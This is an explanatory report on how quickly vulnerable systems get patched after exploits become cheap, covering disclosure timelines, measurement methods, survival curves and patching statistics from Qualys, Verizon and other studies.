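# How Fast Real Systems Are Fixed After Attacks Become Cheap

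## From a known flaw to a fixed system

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. People report new ones every day. In November 2026, the copy of the public list used in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) held more than 418,000 entries. Makers usually publish a fix eventually, but it protects nobody until the people who run the affected machines install it. This report examines how long real systems stay open to an attack after it has become cheap.

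### What makes an attack cheap

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a program, a crafted file or a sequence of commands. Writing one takes skill and time, so attacks become easier when someone else does part of the work, most obviously by publishing an exploit. Researchers post demonstration exploits in public archives such as Exploit-DB, and Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) point out in *The CVE Wayback Machine* that attackers can take them from there and launch them with automated tools such as Metasploit. People who could not write an exploit themselves can then run one against thousands of machines.

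If mathematicians find a faster algorithm for breaking a certain kind of encryption key, every key of that kind gets weaker on the same day, even though nobody made a coding mistake. Each owner then has to replace their key.

An AI model can also substitute for scarce expertise. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, along with the material an outsider would have on the day of the patch. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations under its Project Glasswing, built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The total cost was $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Anthropic was testing its own models on isolated machines, and a real campaign also needs targets, a way to deliver the exploit and a way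 to avoid detection. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on a small pool of specialists.

In all of these cases, the exposed machines already had the flaw the day before, and the same people have to fix it.

### The life of one vulnerability

A hypothetical example shows the usual order of events. A hospital runs a file-transfer program on a server reachable from the internet, and the program has a flaw.

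| Date | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | A programmer introduces the flaw | Maker |
| 9 September 2024 | The hospital installs the program | Operator |
| 2 February 2026 | A researcher finds the flaw | Finder |
| 4 February 2026 | The researcher reports it privately | Finder |
| 27 March 2026 | Developers finish writing the patch | Maker |
| 14 April 2026 | The company releases the patch and a short public notice | Maker |
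| 17 April 2026 | A criminal group has a working exploit | Attacker |
| 21 April 2026 | Attacks begin | Attacker |
| 14 May 2026 | The researcher publishes the full technical details | Finder |
| 7 June 2026 | The hospital installs the patch | Operator |

Real cases often depart from this order. In *Security Econometrics*, a thesis based on about 27,000 vulnerabilities, Frei (2009) assumes only that a flaw exists before anyone discovers it, that discovery comes before disclosure and patching, and that nobody installs a patch before its release. The exploit can appear at almost any point in the sequence.

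Most vulnerabilities are introduced by accident and can go unnoticed for a long time. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), traced about 3,000 of them through the change histories of 682 open-source projects. They checked when the lines changed by each fix had last been edited, which gives a minimum age for the flaw. A third were more than three years old when developers fixed them, and one, in the login system Kerberos, was over 21 years old. Severe flaws were not noticeably younger than mild ones when fixed. So anyone who can search more cheaply has a large stock of old flaws to find.

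**Found.** Frei dates discovery to the moment when somebody first recognises that a defect is a security risk. That person may work for the maker, may be an independent researcher, or may be a criminal who tells nobody, in which case the date may never come out. A vulnerability with no patch yet available is a zero-day. Once the patch has been public for some days it is an N-day, N being the number of days. The hospital's flaw was a zero-day on 13 April and a seven-day on 21 April, when the attacks began. (Usage varies: Xiao and colleagues keep "zero-day" for flaws that the maker does not know about.)

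Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and allows a fixed time, often 90 days, before publishing. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and secrecy keeps attackers from learning of the flaw. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw during the wait. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, which made 90 days look safe. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic is cutting its window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

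**Patch written and released.** A patch is a change to software, released by its maker, that removes a vulnerability. Frei excludes fixes by third parties. Frei also excludes filters that block known attacks, because a filter leaves the flaw in place. Some makers release a patch as soon as it is ready, while others hold it until a fixed date so that operators can plan. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month. The hospital's supplier held a finished patch for 18 days.

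When a flaw is disclosed, it usually gets a CVE record, an entry in a public list that gives each vulnerability a number everyone can use to refer to it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* authorise certain organisations to assign the numbers and publish the records, ideally at the moment of first disclosure. But in Li and Paxson's sample, the earliest public mention of a flaw came a median of 27 days before its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, so a study that takes its dates from such a database can date disclosure about a month late.

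**Exploit written and used.** The invented attackers took a week to go from patch to attack, which is slower than in some real cases. In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw called React2Shell. The first stable release to contain the flaw was a year old, according to Greenbone, which sells vulnerability scanners. Bitdefender (2025), another security company, reported Amazon's finding that groups linked to China were attacking within hours of the disclosure.

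CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, estimated in *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive to federal agencies, that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. Its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, or KEV catalogue, lists the flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks, and many organisations use it to decide what to fix first. But CISA can list a flaw well after attacks begin. Pauley and colleagues recorded hostile traffic to about five million internet addresses over two years. For half of the flaws they compared, they saw attacks more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw.

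**Patch installed.** The last step happens separately on each affected machine, so it has no single date. Large organisations often allow changes only during set maintenance periods and forbid them at other times, such as the end of a financial year. The hospital missed its May maintenance slot because it had frozen all changes during a move to new patient software. Some other operators of the same program will have installed the patch on the first evening, and some never will. Researchers therefore describe this step with a survival curve, which plots the share of systems still vulnerable over time, or with a half-life, the time it takes for the number of vulnerable systems to halve. An operator who cannot patch a machine may still be able to replace or disconnect it. Patching, replacing and disconnecting are all forms of remediation.

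### The maker's delay and the operator's delay

Two organisations kept the hospital's server open, one after the other:

- maker's delay = date of patch release − date of report = 69 days
- operator's delay = date of installation − date of patch release = 54 days

A headline such as "flaws take two months to patch" could refer to either number. The two numbers measure different work by different people, and reducing them requires different remedies. A faster method of writing patches would have shortened only the 69 days. Frei points out that operators have no direct influence on anything before the patch comes out but largely decide what happens afterwards. However, the owners of many embedded devices have no means of patching them.

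The starting date matters as much as the label. Frei measures a maker's delay from public disclosure, because the dates on which makers receive reports are mostly not public. By that measure, the hospital's supplier had a delay of zero days, since it published the notice and the patch together. The missing dates are a serious gap in the evidence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy checked open, machine-readable records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with signs of real attacks, and found a date of report to the maker for none of them. They found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. Figures for the maker's delay therefore come mainly from finders who log their own reports, and those finders choose which products to examine. Installation dates are also private, so researchers have to infer them by scanning the internet or rely on companies that can see inside their customers' networks.

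Long supply chains make the two delays hard to separate, because a supplier can finish a fix before users have a patch to install. When a chip company fixes a flaw in its driver, for example, a phone manufacturer may have to build the fix into its own update before phone owners can install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, calls the wait for a fix to reach the finished product the "upstream patch gap" and says that it significantly lengthens the life of a vulnerability.

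### Why a patch helps attackers too

To remove a flaw, the maker has to change the code that contains it, and anyone with the old and new versions can compare them. The comparison narrows the search from millions of lines to a few altered functions. The attacker then works out what the new code prevents, and so what the old code allowed. This used to be slow, specialised work, which gave operators time to install the fix.

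Open-source projects reveal even more, because developers often publish a fix before they ship the release that contains it. Li and Paxson concluded that attackers who watched the code could often get a head start of weeks or months on users. Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it produced its first working exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before the release containing that fix. They tested the engine outside the full browser, so the result covers only one part of a complete attack. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes an academic system built for the same situation, in which the fix is public and the detailed report is not.

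Secrecy is still a poor alternative. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure. These hidden attacks lasted 312 days on average, and victims had no patch to install. After disclosure the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure thus replaced a few hidden attackers with many visible ones, but operators who know about a flaw can block the vulnerable feature or take the machine offline even before a patch arrives. Makers also work faster under public pressure, according to research by Arora and colleagues that Frei reviews.

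Whether a patch helps the operator or attackers depends on how soon the operator installs it. Before 14 April, perhaps a dozen people knew about the hospital's flaw. The patch released that day let anyone work out the flaw, but the hospital did not install the patch on its server until 7 June. For those 54 days, the hospital was worse off than before the release.

The organisations that find flaws now disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch is released. Project Zero used to withhold them for 30 days so that users could install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of that grace period, arguing that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once and that the wait creates "a false sense of secrecy". She considers it a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption that attackers have an exploit the day a patch is released. Three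 days later, Anthropic shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the older reason for keeping a wait, which is that downstream users need time to deploy the fix before detailed information on exploiting the flaw is public. The public record so far gives Anthropic's caution some support. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable shift in the time from disclosure to attack, although the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. If many attackers still wait for somebody else's write-up, withholding it still gives users more time to install the patch.

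Under its new rule, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details a fixed time after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The limit is 90 days now and will drop to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. A 30-day limit would have put the details of the hospital's flaw online on 6 March, 39 days before the patch. Project Zero is betting that the deadline will get makers to finish patches sooner. Silvanovich is phasing in the shorter limits because the makers she consulted warned that an immediate change could expose users to unfixed flaws.

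## How the speed of fixing is measured

The dates when fixes are installed are private, so researchers check a sample of machines repeatedly and note when the flaw disappears. Most of the evidence comes from scans inside companies' networks, reports sent by software on individual computers, and scans of the whole internet. These methods cover different machines, so the same flaw can appear to be fixed quickly in one study and slowly in another.

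### Scans inside customers' networks

Qualys, a US company, sells vulnerability scanning. Customers can install a scanner behind their firewall to test office computers and internal servers as well as machines that face the internet. *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (Kandek, 2009) analysed 104 million scans that Qualys customers ran in 2008, about four fifths of them from inside the network. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) covers more than 10,000 organisations and about a billion records from 2021 to 2025, all for flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. Each record is an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine, so a flaw shared by 500 laptops counts as 500 instances.

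The record of an instance starts on the day a scan first detects the flaw, so the starting date depends partly on how often the customer scans. A server that nobody added to the scanning schedule never appears. Neither do organisations that don't pay for scanning, and they probably patch more slowly. Qualys also excluded records marked as ignored or disabled, so if a customer ignores a finding because it has decided to accept the risk, the machine remains vulnerable but isn't counted. Qualys sells the automated remediation that its report recommends, which is a reason to be more careful with its interpretations than with its counts.

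### Reports from individual computers

*The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, followed 8.4 million Windows computers over five years. The owners used Symantec security products and had agreed to share data, which Symantec offered to researchers through a platform called WINE. The data recorded which program files appeared on each computer. Nappa and colleagues matched these files to program versions to estimate when a computer moved from a vulnerable version of a program, such as Firefox or Adobe Reader, to a fixed one. They did this for 1,593 flaws in ten programs.

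A scan from outside would have missed these programs, because a browser or document reader doesn't wait for connections from the network. The files also showed that one computer can hold several copies of the same vulnerable code. For example, a printer driver may install its own old copy of Adobe Reader so the owner can read the manual. The owner then updates the main copy and believes the computer is safe. Nappa and colleagues built two working attacks that used such forgotten copies. They also point out that a patched computer can become vulnerable again when someone installs an older program.

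People who buy Symantec's products and agree to share data are not a random sample of computer users. The study also covers only ordinary Windows applications, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone patches web servers, phones or factory controllers.

### Scans of the whole internet

Programs such as ZMap can probe all of the about four billion addresses in the older IPv4 system for one type of service. Companies such as Censys and Shodan scan continuously and sell access to the results. The scanner connects to each address that answers and usually records a banner, a line of text containing the program's name and often its version. It can then compare the version with a list of vulnerable ones, or send a harmless test request that a vulnerable server answers differently from a patched one.

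A test request gives better evidence than a banner, but somebody has to write one for each flaw. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) found that Shodan had test requests for 38 flaws and relied on banners for 8,199. The researchers ran their own test requests for 37 flaws against about 105,000 internet services that Shodan had recorded. Shodan's use of banners badly overcounted vulnerable services, since 95% of the services flagged that way were not vulnerable. Its test requests undercounted them. The researchers confirmed most of the cases flagged with test requests, but also found many vulnerable services that Shodan had missed.

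The 95% false-alarm rate is based on 20 of the 8,199 flaws, and Huang and colleagues say that these may not represent the rest. They also checked their own tests on servers they had put online, knowing which were vulnerable. The tests raised no false alarms but found only 79% of the vulnerable servers. That error is much too small to explain the 95% rate.

Internet-wide scans also cannot reach machines behind a firewall, and they can miscount machines that share one address. Some network owners ask scanning companies to leave them out, which reduces the count of vulnerable machines without any patching. *How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025) used 30 months of Shodan data to track flaws in the KEV catalogue, but Shodan could detect only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws then listed.

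Kopriva also found that the sharpest real drops came from owners retiring old systems. The number of servers with three flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, fell steeply in late April and early May 2023, just after Microsoft ended support for the 2013 edition. Retiring a server removes the danger, but a researcher who mistook that drop for a burst of patching would misjudge how operators respond to a new patch.

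### When the version number misleads

Many false alarms come from backports. A Linux distributor such as Ubuntu often keeps an old version of a program for years so that customers' systems don't change unexpectedly. When the program's makers fix a flaw in their newest version, the distributor copies only the fix into the old one, and the main version number stays the same.

In *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*, West and Moore could measure the effect on Ubuntu servers running OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in remotely, because its banner there includes the distributor's own patch number. For example, one banner gives the version as 7.6p1, which dates from October 2017, but the rest of the line shows that the server has an Ubuntu patch from March 2019.

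West and Moore calculated how long a newer version had been available for each of 4.8 million Ubuntu servers in a Censys scan from August 2020. Judged by the main version number, 80% of the servers were more than three years out of date, but judged by Ubuntu's patch number, about 80% had applied patches immediately.

Those 80% of servers weren't necessarily safe, because Ubuntu issued no backport for 7 of the 27 OpenSSH flaws that West and Moore examined and took a long time to issue some of the others. For example, the makers of OpenSSH fixed CVE-2016-10009 in December 2016, but Ubuntu's backport came out in January 2018. The number of vulnerable servers rose throughout 2017. After the backport came out, more than a million servers received the fix in a short time. Researchers who measured the delay from the makers' fix would attribute a year of it to the operators, although most of them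 had nothing to install.

Most other studies can't use the patch number to correct this error. Red Hat, another large Linux distributor, also relies heavily on backports, but its banners don't include a patch number. The error usually makes patching look slower than it is.

### Survival curves and unfinished cases

Once researchers have dates for a group of machines, they can draw its survival curve, S(t), which shows the share of machines still vulnerable t days after some starting date. If S(30) = 40%, four machines in ten are still vulnerable after 30 days. The median time to fix is the day on which S(t) falls to 50%.

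Some fix dates are missing. The study may end before the owner fixes the machine, or researchers may lose track of it because its address changes or its owner cancels a subscription. In these cases, which statisticians call censored, researchers know only that the machine was still vulnerable at the last check.

Gaps between scans cause a less obvious kind of censoring. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which follows upgrades to a language used by many websites, dates each upgrade to the day a scan first found the fixed version, but the owner could have upgraded at any time since the previous scan. If scans are two weeks apart, a difference of a few days between two groups' upgrade dates means little.

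The usual way to handle machines that drop out is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. On each day when owners fix some machines, the researcher multiplies the previous value of S by the proportion that stayed vulnerable:

new S = old S × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of machines still vulnerable and under observation just before a day's fixes, and d is the number that owners fix that day. An invented study of ten servers shows how the calculation works.

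| Day | Vulnerable and under observation | Fixed | Lost from view | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 100% × 8/10 = 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% × 6/8 = 60% |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45% × 2/3 = 30% |
| 90 (study ends) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

At the end, 20% of the group would be vulnerable if both lost servers had received the patch, and 40% if neither had. To get the estimate of 30%, the researcher assumes that their owners kept patching at the same rate as everyone else. That assumption fails if neglected servers are more likely to disappear, for instance because owners are replacing old equipment.

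Leaving out the unfinished cases would make the median repair time a third as long as it should be. The six servers with a known repair date took 3, 3, 10, 10, 30 and 60 days, so their median is 10 days. With the unfinished cases included, S(t) doesn't fall below 50% until day 30.

### Half-lives and the long tail

The simplest model of patching assumes that owners fix the same proportion of the remaining vulnerable machines every day. The curve is then the same as for radioactive decay:

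S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the half-life h is 30 days, half of the vulnerable machines are still vulnerable after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90.

Kandek found a half-life of about 30 days in the 2008 scans. The curves levelled off at 5–10% of the instances, although that half-life would have left fewer than 1% after seven months. Some of the remaining machines ran old applications that didn't work with the patch, and administrators had forgotten others. Administrators also kept bringing old flaws back by setting up new machines from old copies of software.

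The newer data from Qualys show the same problem. In the reporting year that ended in October 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue. Under the constant-rate model, that implies a half-life of 18.5 days, with 3% still open after three months. The actual figure at three months was 20.6%.

An obvious repair is to assume that some machines never get the patch. If c is the share that stays vulnerable and owners fix the rest at a constant rate, then:

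S(t) = c + (1 − c) × 2^(−t/h)

This is a mixture model because it combines two groups of machines. Setting c to 9%, the share still open after a year, gives the rest a half-life of 15.5 days. The model now matches the one-year figure, but it still predicts only about half the real share open at three months.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Open in the Qualys data | Constant rate | One rate, 9% never fixed | Two rates, 8% never fixed |
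|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | 77% | 76% | 64% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 0.1% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 9.0% | 0% | 9% | 9% |

The last column comes much closer because it adds a slow group. It assumes that owners had already fixed 14% of instances when CISA listed the flaw, as the data show. Another 53% have a half-life of 10 days, 25% have one of 80 days, and 8% stay open. Other combinations would fit about as well, so these exact groups shouldn't be taken literally. But the general pattern is plausible, since Kandek found a half-life of 21 days in service companies and 51 days in manufacturing. A curve that combines fast and slow groups flattens once the fast ones finish, even if nobody in the slow group has given up.

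A half-life is therefore risky to extrapolate, because it can describe the first month quite well and still be wrong by a factor of six after three months. Kopriva's charts also differ from the model in shape. For most flaws, the number of vulnerable addresses fell in a roughly straight line before levelling out, whereas at a constant rate it would fall steeply at first and then gradually slow.

It is also unclear how much of the last 9% will really never get a patch. Qualys counted 47.1 million instances as open when its observation ended and 47.3 million as open at day 364. Many of these flaws had joined the catalogue less than a year before the data ended. The nearly identical counts imply that Qualys treated an instance last checked on day 200, for example, as still open on day 364. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would have treated it as censored. If so, the curve flattens partly because the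 data stop, and the true share after a year is lower than 9%. (Qualys warns about short observation periods too, but expects them to make the tail look slightly better than it is.)

In the mixture model, "never fixed" means "not fixed during the observation period". Older data suggest that many such instances are fixed later. For the reporting year that ended in October 2022, 12.3 million instances were open after 364 days, and customers later closed more than a third of them.

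### Why the medians disagree

Published figures for the typical time to fix a known-exploited flaw range from just over a week to more than six weeks. Much of this variation comes from how the time is measured, not how well organizations patch. The same Qualys records for the year ending in October 2025 yield five different figures.

| Days | When the clock starts | Which figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A scan first detects the flaw on the machine | Median of closed instances |
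| 13 | CISA lists the flaw | Median of closed instances |
| About 17 | CISA lists the flaw | Median of all instances, estimated from the survival curve |
| 23.6 | A scan first detects the flaw on the machine | Mean of closed instances |
| 36.5 | CISA lists the flaw | Mean of closed instances |

Changing the starting date raises the median from 9 days to 13. Including the instances nobody had closed raises it to about 17. The means are higher than the medians because a few repairs were very slow.

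Leaving out open cases probably also explains why Qualys' report gives two different figures for the share still open after about three months. The main text gives 11.9% at 90 days, while the appendix gives 20.6% at 91 days. Qualys says the two parts use slightly different 12-month periods, so figures may differ slightly. But removing the instances that never closed from the appendix curve lowers the share at 91 days to about 13%, close to the figure in the main text.

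A median of closed cases can also stay the same while patching gets worse. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who leads threat research at Qualys, cites the steady nine-day median as evidence that defenders did not slow down in 2025. The argument is weak because an instance that stays open for a year is never counted in that median. The mean has a similar problem. It fell from 79.5 days in the oldest data to 23.6 in the newest, but slow repairs from the latest year had less time to be finished and counted.

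Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines data from almost a hundred contributors, gives a median of 43 days for an organisation to reach "full resolution" of a flaw. Full resolution presumably means that the organisation has fixed every affected machine. Organisations fully resolved only 26% of the flaws. The 43 days almost certainly cover only resolved cases, because a median of all cases would require at least half of them to be resolved.

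The unit of measurement alone could account for the gap between 9 days and 43. Suppose an organisation has 20 affected machines, each fixed independently with a half-life of nine days. The chance that all 20 are fixed by day t is (1 − 2^(−t/9))^20, which reaches 50% at about 44 days. This is only an illustration, because in practice one update run may fix hundreds of machines at once. Verizon reports a real example of the same effect in suppliers' cloud accounts that lacked a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Suppliers resolved half of these findings within a month, but only 23% of suppliers resolved all of theirs.

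These distinctions are easy to lose when others repeat the number. Tenable (2026), a competitor of Qualys, calls Verizon's 43 days the median "time-to-patch", which a reader could easily take to mean the time to patch one machine.

Different people patch at different speeds. In the WINE data, Nappa and colleagues found that it took a median of 45 days for half of the vulnerable computers to get a patch. It took 24 days for software developers' computers and 18 days for security analysts' computers.

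## How fast organisations patch the machines they manage

Companies, hospitals and public bodies usually employ people whose job includes installing patches. Measurements of how quickly they do it go back to 2004. In most studies, organisations took two to seven weeks to fix half of the affected machines, and the figures show no clear trend towards faster patching.

### Half-lives from 2004 to 2020

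The longest series comes from Qualys' scans of its customers' networks. In 2004 the half-life of a critical flaw, meaning one that gives an attacker control of the machine, was about 30 days. In 2008 it was 29.5 days, according to Kandek's analysis of 72 million detections of critical flaws at about 3,500 organisations. Maintaining that speed took customers more work, because the number of disclosed flaws had more than doubled and researchers had turned from servers to desktop programs, which gave administrators many more applications to update.

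Organisations patched some of those desktop programs far more slowly than average. Adobe released critical patches for its document reader in mid-March and mid-May 2009. Kandek found that more than 80% of machines needed both, whereas with a 30-day half-life about a quarter would still have needed the March patch when the May one came out.

By 2013 the half-life for flaws in Internet Explorer, then Microsoft's browser, was 17 days, according to Qualys' *Internet Explorer Half-life 2013*. The company compared this with the earlier 30-day average and called it good progress. But the earlier average covered every kind of software, and Kandek had already noticed that administrators updated operating systems more promptly than many other programs. Internet Explorer came with Windows and was patched through the same channel, so at least part of the improvement may come from measuring a product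 that gets patched quickly.

*Prioritization to Prediction*, a later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, again found a delay of about a month. Organisations generally needed that long after a patch's release to fix half of their vulnerable machines. The study tracked 473 flaws that attackers had used, all from 2019, until mid-2020. Kenna, which sold software for ranking flaws, supplied data from hundreds of organisations and paid Cyentia, a research firm, to analyse them.

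### One computer, two vulnerable copies

The Symantec data that Nappa and colleagues published in 2015 cover individual programs on computers belonging to all sorts of users, not only organisations. Among computers with business software from companies such as SAP or Citrix, the median time to patch half of the vulnerable machines was 30 days, compared with 45 days for all users. The 30-day figure is similar to the one from the Qualys scans.

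The 45-day median understates how long patching took. Nappa and colleagues sorted their 1,593 flaws into 408 groups, each fixed by a single new program version. In about 22% of the groups, fewer than half the vulnerable machines were patched by the end of the study, and the median excludes these groups. Including them would raise it above 45 days but not above 100, because 54% of the groups had half their machines patched within 100 days.

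Excluding Chrome, which updated itself, the median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers ranged from 27 days for the email program Thunderbird to 268 days for Apple's media player QuickTime. It was 79 days for Word, 188 for Adobe Reader and 247 for Flash, which played video and animation in browsers. Users of Wireshark, a network analysis tool, had to install every update by hand, and no group of Wireshark flaws was patched on half of the vulnerable computers.

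For 54 of the flaws, Nappa and colleagues could also date the first public exploit or the first attack that Symantec's software detected. The median share of vulnerable computers still unpatched on that date was 86%. The exploit had probably existed for some time before anyone recorded it, so the researchers say that a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when the exploit first appeared. The sample is small, and the figures show only how many computers were open to attack. Antivirus software or other protections may have stopped many attacks on unpatched computers.

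Shared code makes the problem worse. The study found 80 flaws in code that two programs had in common, such as the Mozilla libraries in both Firefox and Thunderbird. Patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and in the worst case 118 days apart. During that time, an attacker could study the first patch to learn how to attack the second program. Attackers typically took about 19 days after disclosure to produce an exploit, so the gap between patches was often long enough to put the second program's users at risk.

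One flaw from 2011 affected both Flash and Adobe Reader, which contained its own copy of the Flash code. Nappa and colleagues cite an estimate that this flaw featured in 30% of targeted email attacks that year. Patching of Flash started three days after disclosure and patching of Reader after nine. Half of the vulnerable Reader copies had the fix after 152 days, but fewer than half of the separate Flash installations had it when the study ended. Studies that follow one program at a time will therefore count some computers as fixed when an attacker can still get in through another program.

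### Flaws known to be under attack, 2021 to 2025

The best recent data are four years of survival curves that Qualys prepared for Verizon's 2026 report. They cover flaws listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, and each year runs from November to October. The table gives the share of instances of these flaws still unfixed. The first row is calculated from the published counts.

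| Days after CISA listed the flaw | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The first year is a poor baseline because CISA had just launched the catalogue and organisations were still learning to use it. After that, patching improved for a year and then fell back to roughly its earlier level.

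The counts suggest that Qualys's customers patched more slowly in the last year, whatever the reason. Qualys maintains that they did not, and that a growing workload overwhelmed them. Of the instances still open on the day CISA listed the flaw, owners fixed 66% within four weeks in 2023–24 and 59% in 2024–25. In 2024–25 they had also fixed a smaller share of instances before the listing, which accounts for about half of the rise in the seven-day figure but only about a quarter of the rise in the 28-day figure.

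Verizon's own measures also show slower and less complete patching. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fix a KEV flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of KEV flaws fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix, up from 11. These figures are not fully independent of the survival curves, because Qualys and its competitor Tenable both contributed data to Verizon.

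The data stop in the autumn of 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that this was before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so AI cannot be the main reason for the decline. For the same reason, the 43-day figure does not show how quickly organisations are patching the many flaws that AI models found in 2026.

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found slower patching in data from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports median patch times of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for the rest. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's appears to count from disclosure, while Qualys counts from CISA's listing, which may come much later. That could explain part of the gap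 between 87 days and the roughly 17 days in which half of the Qualys instances closed. Both figures leave plenty of time for attacks. Perhaps more important, the median in Moody's data was only 20 days shorter for flaws that attackers were known to have used.

### Which machines wait longest

In the 2008 scans, Kandek found half-lives of 21 days for service companies, 23 for finance, 24 for wholesale and retail, 38 for health care and 51 for manufacturing. Newer data make it harder to believe that some industries are simply better at patching.

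Tenable (2025) compared average repair times by industry for 17 flaws in edge devices, the firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar equipment that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Consulting firms' patching speed varied widely by product. They were the fastest industry to patch two flaws in Citrix gateways, taking 160 days on average, but the slowest to patch a SonicWall flaw, at 52 days, and two flaws in Fortinet's firewall software, at more than 260 days.

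The product mattered more than the industry. Even the slowest industries took only a week on average to patch a flaw in FortiManager, a Fortinet tool for managing many firewalls, while even the fastest took more than 260 days to patch two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access gateways. Timing may explain some of this difference, because Fortinet disclosed the FortiManager flaw only six months before Tenable published, which left less time for very slow repairs to enter the average. But the biotechnology and chemicals industry took just nine days to patch a third Ivanti flaw, disclosed within weeks of the other two.

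Qualys found a similar spread in 52 KEV flaws from the past four years. It picked flaws for which it had complete attack dates, so famous ones are probably over-represented. On laptops and desktop computers, the median time to close an instance was consistently under 14 days. Servers and network equipment often took months.

| Flaw | Where it is | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
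| SpoolFool | Printing service in Windows | 13 | 62 |
| Spring4Shell | Toolkit for writing Java programs | 49 | 266 |
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup software | 116 | 196 |
| CVE-2023-21839 | Oracle's WebLogic application server | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Routers and switches | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ | Software that passes messages between programs | 530 | 459 |

Spring4Shell and ActiveMQ are harder to patch because developers build the affected components into other products. An operator may not know that the component is there, or may have to wait for the other product's maker to supply an update.

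In Verizon's reporting period, Tenable found the highest share of unfixed machines for flaws in software development tools. Next came hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one physical machine, and then tools for managing computers remotely. In nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines were unfixed, far above the 9% that Qualys found open after a year. One likely reason for the difference is that Tenable averaged across flaws, which would give a flaw on a few hundred servers the same weight as one on ten million laptops. In the Qualys totals, the laptop flaw would count for far more.

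An organisation's size also affects the figures for complete repair. With the nine-day half-life from the earlier illustration, an organisation with 20 affected machines has an even chance of finishing by day 44. At the same half-life, one with 400 affected machines doesn't reach an even chance until day 83. A large organisation will therefore look slower on Verizon's measure even if it patches each machine just as quickly.

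The figure of 400 machines is realistic. Follina, a 2022 flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer with a crafted Word document, affected more than 6,000 organisations in the Qualys data, and the average one had about 400 vulnerable machines. About 65 of them were still open after three months and 15 after a year. Verizon would not count the flaw as fully fixed even then, with 96% of the machines patched, and one open machine can be enough for an attacker to get in.

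### Why patches wait

Installing a patch on one machine often takes minutes. Most of the delay comes from what has to happen first.

To patch a machine, someone has to know that it exists and contains the vulnerable software. Organisations lose track of test servers, equipment from companies they have bought, and the second copies of programs that Nappa and colleagues found. Nappa and colleagues also cite research in which a typical Windows user had to manage 14 updaters, one for Windows and 13 for other software.

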